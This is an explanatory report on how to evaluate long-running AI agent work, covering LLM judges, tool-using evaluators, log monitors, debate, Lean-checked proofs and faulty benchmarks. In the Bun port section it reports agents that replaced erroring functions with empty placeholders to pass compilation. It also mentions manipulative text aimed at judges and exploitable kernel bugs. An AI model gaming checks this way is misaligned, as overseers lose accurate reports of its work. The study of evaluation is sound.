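A test that counts only the faulty runs a judge flags can hide this limit, as *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) showed with a simulated support desk. Mohammadi inserted single faults into correct runs and gave a 14-billion-parameter judge only the customer's request and the final reply. On four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, but it flagged the corresponding correct runs just as often. When the judge saw every step but was still told to assess only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than correct ones. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points.

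### Giving a judge the source material

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, kept the judges the same and varied what they saw. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. A system retrieved three passages and answered that it could not estimate the cost from them. A judge that read only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also read the passages, it noticed that the first gave a price range per square foot.

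Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a dataset of claims with source documents. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it doesn't flag, so guessing would score about 50%. The judges scored 56.5% to 58.7% without the source and 77.5% to 79.5% with it. The worst judge with the source therefore scored almost 19 points higher than the best judge without it.

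In another test, judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source found 98% as many errors as they did with all of it. But they needed the material the work was based on. On news summaries, including a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of the precision gained from the article. A plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

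A judge without the relevant material can also make work worse if a system acts on its complaints. In an instruction-following test, a model's answers initially met 84% of the requirements. After the model revised them on the advice of a judge that hadn't seen the task, they met 70%. They met 87% when the model was told to revise without being given any complaints, and 90% when it was given an accurate list of failures. Most real judges see at least the user's request, but advice from a judge that saw the request and not the constraints lowered the score nearly as much. If the database company sends its evaluator's complaints back to the agent, the agent could make a sound migration worse.

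### Judges that look for evidence themselves

In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 516 agent runs that involved web searches, files, databases and office software. For runs involving files, databases or office software, they replayed the agent's recorded actions to recreate the environment as the agent had left it. The same model then judged each run twice, once from the record alone and once with tools to inspect that environment. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of successful runs that the judge approves with the share of its approvals that are correct.

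| Type of task | GPT-5-mini, record only | GPT-5-mini, with tools | DeepSeek-V3.2, record only | DeepSeek-V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentations | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Files | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres databases | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| All tasks, including others | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

The gains were smallest for database tasks, which are the most like the migration. If half the database runs succeeded, a judge that approved every run would score about 67, so GPT-5-mini with tools may have done no better than that. The gains may have been small because a record of database commands and their results already contains much of the evidence, while a record of mouse clicks shows little of what ended up on a slide.

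DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools outperformed every model that judged from the record alone, including Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 75.1. GPT-5-mini with tools scored slightly below Gemini. Giving DeepSeek more turns to interact with the environment improved its verdicts, but increasing reasoning effort helped less consistently. GPT-5-mini with tools scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

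You et al. compared five agentic judges with three that only reason and found no general advantage for the agentic ones.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge | Agentic | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Model | Agentic | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Agentic | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agentic | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
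| Themis | Agentic | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Reasoning only | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Reasoning only | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Reasoning only | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

TIR-Judge, which can run code while it reasons, did best on RewardBench and RM-Bench, but two of the reasoning judges slightly outperformed it on JudgeBench. The other agentic judges all did worse than the reasoning judges on RM-Bench. On these benchmarks, a judge picks the better of two finished answers, which it can often do from the packet alone. The judges also run on different models. The comparison therefore provides only weak evidence about the effect of tools, and little about jobs where the packet leaves out important information.

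In *Proof of Time* (January 2026), Ye, Chen and colleagues studied a kind of evaluation where nobody can run a test yet. They had models judge research ideas by predicting, for instance, which of four new papers would collect the most citations, what award a paper would win, or which professor had written it. In one condition the model saw only the question, and in the other it could use Python and a command line to search files of older records, without internet access.

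With up to 50 messages, access to tools and files raised average accuracy on questions about professors from near zero to about two thirds. It added about ten percentage points on citations and hardly anything on awards. The model without tools also lacked the files, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the files. The professor questions depend on publication lists, and a model might have done well without tools if someone had pasted the right list into its prompt.

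Agents also needed enough messages to use what they had. The table gives accuracy across all tasks for agents with extra instructions on using their tools.

| Model | 15 messages | 30 messages | 50 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 28.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17.9% | 39.3% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.7% | 55.6% | 53.6% |

With small budgets, some agents did no better than the same model answering directly, or did worse, although agents often used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. In 29% of the 1,759 runs that Ye and colleagues analyzed, the agent ran out of messages before it answered, often because it kept repeating searches. A company that gives its evaluator tools but tightly limits its steps could end up with a worse evaluator.

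### Evaluators that write their own tests

An evaluator that is allowed to run code can also write a program to do the checking. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the instructions and environments for 222 tasks and asked them to write, for each task, a program that passes or fails any proposed solution. It then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual but valid solutions, ordinary errors and deliberate attempts to fool the check.

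The programs were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Those written by the best model, GPT-6-astra, rejected 94.6% of invalid solutions but accepted 67.4% of valid ones. The gap was widest on tasks judged by the agent's interactions with an environment or the state it left behind, which are also what matters in a migration. On these tasks, the 19 models' programs accepted an average of 27.7% of valid solutions.

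This is hard partly because a program of this kind has to accept every valid solution, while an agent solving the task needs to find only one. A company that reviews a single migration has an easier job. But the errors also show how an evaluator can mislead itself. In one customer-service task, an agent's program rejected all nine valid solutions. Its list of permitted operations left out a harmless query that valid solutions used, and the solution the agent wrote to test the program left out the same query, so the test could not expose the mistake.

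In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from programs that rejected everything. Testing a program on one known correct solution would reveal this fault, but some agents submitted programs they had never seen accept a solution. More reasoning hardly changed GPT-6-astra's overall score. On 30 of 32 customer-service tasks in one scaffold, high reasoning effort led the model to use up its 20 test executions before it had written any program. This never happened at low effort.

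*VerifierBench* also measures how much an evaluator's performance depends on its scaffold, unlike leaderboards for agents that produce work. On a scale where constant verdicts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54.0 in a common scaffold and 66.2 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6-sol scored 52.9 in the common scaffold and 26.2 in Codex. Reasoning settings also differed between scaffolds, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference in scores. These differences are about as large as those between scaffolds for agents that produce work.

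### Monitors that read the agent's files and records

An agent's files and records are useful only if the evaluator can find the important parts. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested this with eight models. One of their tests uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads the record up to the objection and has to identify the decision the user should check. In another, five changes hidden in a code repository violate its documentation but pass all existing tests.

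All monitors had access to the evidence, in one condition as the original files or records and in the other as a version in which software had grouped related requests, actions and results. GPT-5.6 Sol cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 55% of the coding sessions when given the original records and in 61% when given the organized version. No model did better. For the hidden code changes, the organized version raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for finding the right place from 0.43 to 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score for understanding what had changed stayed at 0.60.

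Long records made the task harder. Averaged over three models, the share of sessions with a correct piece of evidence fell from 67% for the shortest third of records to 42% for the longest third. Organizing the evidence raised the share for the longest third by about 11 percentage points. An evaluator given a complete log of the database agent's 400 tool calls might therefore miss proof of a flaw that the log contains.

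### Debate as a way to supply evidence

A judge that can't look for evidence may still get it from someone who can. In early debate experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, and their arguments helped the judge answer questions about it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 finding by Kenton and colleagues that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, judging with debate was not consistently better than judging alone. Other researchers have created a difference in information by giving debaters tools that the judge lacks.

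Carro and colleagues relied instead on a difference in ability. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments before human or AI judges. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Human accuracy did not improve when a single AI expert argued for one answer. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%. Claude Sonnet 4's drop could be due to chance.

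The contrast between humans and models arose partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. These judges had much more to correct than models that were already right 85% of the time. Still, the models' results are a reason not to assume that a weaker AI judge benefits from an exchange between stronger models. In the database case, a debater with access to the log could quote the decisive line, but a judge without the log couldn't tell whether the quotation was real.

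### What the agent learned and what its notes preserve

After nine hours, the database agent has information that is in neither its weights nor the code it submits, including which tables it opened, which explanations it rejected, and which errors disappeared for no known reason. Its notes file preserves some of this, but it might include the line "all amounts are in cents" without recording that the agent looked at only 20 rows before writing it.

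Information theory limits what an evaluator can recover from such notes. Let F be whether the migration is flawed, H the agent's full history and N its notes. If the agent writes the notes from the history alone, then

I(F; N) ≤ I(F; H)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Notes can never contain more information about the flaw than the history does. A real evaluator may still do better with good notes, because it reads a short text more reliably than a long one. Kumar and colleagues' result with 11% of the source is an encouraging sign, but that 11% was the part closest to the claims under examination. The database agent decides what to write down before anyone knows what the evaluator will question, and it may leave out exactly the details that would cast doubt on its conclusions.

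Conversation history could also bias the evaluator. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued that a model reviews its work better in a new session because the original conversation anchors its judgment. The data came from 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) with 150 planted errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song reanalyzed the data without a run of uncertain origin and found F1 scores of 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

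The reviewers in the original session also saw the request behind the work, and those in the new session didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the history. Planted errors are also a poor guide to a case like the migration. The conversation in which a model wrote a tutorial probably contains little that would help a reviewer find an error someone planted in the tutorial, but the migration agent's history may contain the only evidence of its mistake.

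An evaluator can also have its own memory. You et al. distinguish a running record of the current evaluation, stored files the judge can reopen, and lessons from earlier cases. Most agentic judges keep only the running record. Tests of an early agentic judge suggested that its memory helped little and could spread errors from one step to the next. A database evaluator with a record of a refund problem from the last migration could check refunds first, but if its earlier verdict was wrong, it might repeat the mistake.

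### The same tools, the same observations or an independent test

An evaluator may need the same tools as the agent, the same observations, or an independent way to test the result. With the same tools, it can take the same kinds of action, such as running code and querying the database. With the same observations, it can see what the agent's actions returned. An independent test compares the result with evidence that does not depend on the agent's assumptions. Three hypothetical flaws in the migration show why one of these can't always replace another.

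| Flaw | Same tools | Same observations | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new code crashes when a customer has no payments | Running the code on such a customer reveals it | The log shows nothing if the agent never tried this case | A trial with varied customers reveals it |
| The payment provider's server failed during the night and the agent skipped 200 payments | A call made today succeeds and reveals nothing | The log contains the server's error | A comparison with bank records reveals missing payments but not the cause |
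| The agent took every amount to be in cents and wrote its tests accordingly | The agent's tests pass again | The log may show amounts in euros, if the agent opened the right rows | A comparison with bank records reveals wrong amounts |

The evaluator needs little more than a code runner to detect the crash, and could do without the agent's notes. To detect the skipped payments, it needs a log of the agent's calls, ideally one that makes failed calls easy to find.

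The wrong currency unit is harder to catch, because tools and observations can both lead an evaluator to repeat the agent's reasoning. The agent in the customer-service task made a similar mistake when it tested its program with a solution based on the same assumption. Bank records are useful because someone else produced them for another purpose, but they can reveal errors only in what they record. If the migration left every balance correct but let any employee read every customer's card number, comparing the balances with bank records would not reveal the problem.

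More access also carries risks. An agentic judge that opens the agent's files may encounter text designed to manipulate it, and one that can write to the live payment system could damage that system. With a read-only log and a disposable copy of the database, an evaluator can do less damage and doesn't have to trust the agent's summary as much. But the company can't compare migrated balances with bank records until someone has run the migration code, at least on a copy. If the company refuses to run the code for fear of a Trojan, the evaluator can only read the code and the log.

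## How the work of very large agent systems was checked in 2026

A company that can't give its evaluator everything the agent had may still be able to test the result from outside. In 2026, OpenAI accepted a mathematical proof after such testing, and the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, accepted a rewrite of their code. In both cases, large groups of agents had done more work than a single copy of their model could have done in the same time. However, audits of physics and coding benchmarks that year found that some answer keys and tests had rejected correct work. These cases are known because they were successes or failures worth reporting, so they show what can happen but not how often.

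### A proof found by 10,000 agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the speed can grow without bound when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

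The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It took 88 hours and produced 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. People guided the search by moving agents from other problems and passing the best ideas between groups.

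At least two sets of weights contributed to the proof, because OpenAI moved the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the search. It would therefore be hard to say what counts as an evaluator copy of this system. Repeating the run would also be expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

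GPT-6 Astra translated the proof into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, so OpenAI didn't need to repeat the run to check the result. The translation and check took 17 hours in total. Lean's kernel, a fairly small program, decides whether a proof is valid. It applies fixed rules of logic to confirm that every step follows from axioms, definitions and theorems it has already checked, and it rejects the proof if a step is missing or wrong.

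The Lean kernel has no weights and uses very little computing compared with the search. It doesn't need the agents' messages, notes or failed attempts, because the truth of a theorem doesn't depend on anything the agents observed. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs an opponent to point out the wrong step, because checking every step would require too much human judgment. The kernel can check every step of a Lean proof because each check takes little computing.

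GPT-6 Astra is weaker than the model that found the proof, but nobody has to trust its reasoning, because the kernel will reject any step where it makes a logical mistake in the translation. The translation may still have taken a lot of inference compute, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of agents or tokens. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) describes producing computer-checkable proofs as "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recalls in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that earlier projects of this kind needed teams of volunteers.

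Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in OpenAI's result. Fortnow mentions that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who works on related equations, held back one result because its Lean check hadn't finished.

### What a checked proof leaves open

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. OpenAI's repository of Lean files, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes the main result in words: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time. The meaning of the Lean version depends on its definitions of "smooth", "solution" and "energy".

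Suppose someone defines a solution by two conditions that contradict each other. No fluid would then have a solution, and a very short proof would establish that some fluid has none. Lean's kernel would accept the proof because it is valid. One way to catch this mistake is to prove in Lean that a fluid at rest, with no force acting on it, has a solution under the same definition. A subtler mistake could pass this test, so an expert also has to read the definitions, but that is much less work than reading the proof.

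Errors of this kind occur. In January 2026, Vergo and Skrivan (2026) discussed another claimed solution in a chat among Lean users. It relied on an earlier Lean version of the Navier–Stokes problem, from a collection that Skrivan remembered as mostly AI-generated. Skrivan thought this version was wrong, partly because its definition of a solution contained an ordinary real number T, apparently the time at which the solution ends, while the prize problem is about solutions that continue forever.

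In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu argue that published success rates for AI theorem provers mix up three questions: whether the proof is faithful, whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and whether the problem is vacuous. The kernel can help with only the first.

The producer of a proof should also be unable to change the statement. The developers of Lean recommend a tool called Comparator for high-risk cases, in which they include "unaligned AI". Someone first writes a "challenge" file in a trusted environment, with the theorem and its definitions but no proof. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and has the kernel check it. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, Comparator also ensures that the proof is about the same statement as the challenge file and uses only permitted axioms. Without the limit on axioms, a producer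 could add the desired theorem as an axiom. OpenAI's repository includes instructions for running this check.

Rute (2025) suggested writing challenge files for many open problems, so that everyone works toward the same formal statement, but warned that such a statement could be wrong. If people agree on a statement before anyone has a proof, they can't adapt it to what a particular system managed to prove.

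The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, the developers of Lean (2026) fixed one that let a malicious program make the kernel accept any statement. A reader of Fortnow's post thought a wrongly written statement was the more likely problem, since kernel bugs seem to matter only when someone deliberately exploits them. Another reader replied that a large group of unsupervised agents might deliberately exploit them.

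A valid proof also doesn't show how the agents behaved while searching for it. The kernel would have accepted the same proof even if an agent had broken out of its sandbox. OpenAI used separate monitoring and isolation to guard against this. Checking the proof doesn't settle who deserves credit, either. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents didn't see a competing team's unpublished work, but that it can't rule out that anonymized data from the team's use of its products helped improve its models.

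### The port of Bun to Rust

Most software has no precise statement of what it should do, so a kernel has nothing to check it against. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a case where an existing program and its tests provided much of what was missing. Bun was 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and it suffered from crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects code with many of the errors that cause such problems. Over 11 days in May 2026, Jarred Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translate the whole program into Rust. Up to about 64 copies of the model worked at the same time, and the work cost about $165,000 at public prices.

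Several checks decided whether Sumner would accept the result:

- The Rust compiler checked all the code and at one stage reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents then fixed.
- Two more copies of the model reviewed each change and looked for reasons why it was wrong.
- Bun's existing tests had to pass on all six platforms. On Linux, they made almost 1.4 million individual comparisons.
- Sumner read a lot of the old and new code side by side, and checked whether the reviewing copies were catching discrepancies.

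The tests were independent of the agents that wrote the code. Bun's developers had written them for the old version, and they worked equally well with the new one because they were in TypeScript and the port was meant to keep Bun's behavior the same. Before merging the code, Sumner made sure that the tests were really running, that none had been skipped, and that all of them passed.

This last precaution was sensible because the agents had already passed one check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get all parts of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which compiled. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

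The reviewers were copies of the model, given a different context from the author's. In one example, a reviewer saw only the code change, not the author's reasoning, and was told to assume the change was wrong. The new code passed memory to an outside library but freed it immediately, before the library had used it. The library would then have freed it a second time. The compiler had accepted the code because Rust's guarantees don't cover what an outside library does.

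So copies of a model can find serious errors in each other's work, even with much less information than the author had. The case doesn't show how many errors the reviewers missed, or whether reviewers from another developer would have found more, though Lu and colleagues' results suggest they might have. Reviewing also took up half the copies in a typical group, in which one copy wrote a fix, two reviewed it and one applied their suggestions.

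At least 19 errors that the port introduced got past all of these checks. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside an "assert" check. The agents translated this as Rust's "debug_assert!", but the compiler leaves that check and the code inside it out of the version that users install. One of these checks contained code that updated a list Bun needed to reload web pages during development, so reloading worked in debug builds but sometimes failed for users. An author and reviewers with the same weights may be prone to the same misreading, though a human reviewer could easily miss it too.

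In another case, the tests probably never reached the conditions in which the error appears. The old program could track 8.4 million long file names. An agent put in a temporary value, described as a "stand-in" in a comment next to it, that lowered the limit to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit.

The bugs in the old version also indicate how much the tests leave out. Sumner lists 128 that the new version fixes, even though the old version had presumably passed all the same tests.

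Sumner treated merging the code as a decision to continue, not as a judgment that it was ready for general release. Afterwards, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and began continuous fuzzing, in which software feeds a program many unusual inputs to try to make it fail. The fuzzer ran Bun's parsers, which read code and data files, 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. In June, Anthropic began shipping the new version inside Claude Code, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in an installed copy. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so most of the evidence about this port comes from the company that sells the model.

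### Answer keys and tests that rejected correct work

A fixed benchmark can become less useful as the systems it tests improve. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and on 10 of them the tests reject every correct solution. A model that can solve 30% of the other 90 fails 73 tasks in total, and faulty tests account for about 14% of those failures. A model that can solve 95% of the other 90 fails only 14 or 15 tasks, and faulty tests account for about 69% of those failures, so developers who study them are mostly studying mistakes in the benchmark.

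*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary single agents, not large groups, on 50 unpublished problems from current research in theoretical physics. Experts contributed the problems, and the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of under $3 per problem.

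The system's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had contributed the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of the system's disputed answers turned out to be right. The experts found it easier to recognize the right answer once they had a competing one to compare with their own, which supports the premise that evaluating is easier than producing. But they had to redo part of the work to settle the disagreement, and grading from the original answer key alone would have left correct answers marked wrong.

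The grading covered only the final numbers, so a flawed derivation with the right result would have passed. An answer key can also contain the same error as the agent's answer, even if whoever wrote the key shares no weights with the agent. Many of the problems adapt calculations from published papers. If the expert and the agent both relied on the same mistake in a paper, their answers would agree and nobody would have a reason to recheck them.

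Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined 308 apparent errors on six other physics benchmarks. Experts attributed 194 of them to faulty questions or answer keys, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. In one case, the answer key gave the tension in a rope as (√6/18)·P, where P is a weight. The model gave the equivalent answer P/(3√6), but the grading software marked it wrong. Most of the 308 apparent errors came from questions on which the software had marked every attempt wrong, so the figures do not show how often the software was wrong overall.

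Tests of computer code have similar faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems. Three experts had already reviewed every problem when OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024.

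In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the description, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The original developers had written the tests to check their own change. Bun's tests had an advantage because the new program was supposed to do the same things as the old one.

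Tests like these favor a model that already knows the expected answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One required an option called "edit_only", and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered this option from the software's release notes. Because the model had seen the solution in training, it passed a test that programmers failed when they solved the problem in their own way.

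OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The audit behind this estimate relied partly on AI agents that could run the tests and inspect the code. The agents caught many of the problems that people found, but they were weakest at spotting tests that let incomplete solutions pass. People named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents' review found it in 4.1%.

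For a company that relies on an evaluator, tests that accept incomplete work are more dangerous than tests that reject correct work. They are also harder to notice, because people have a reason to recheck a test when it rejects an agent's answer, as they did in TheoPhysEval. If the database company investigates only the migrations its evaluator rejects, it will find the false alarms but miss the flawed migrations that the evaluator approved.
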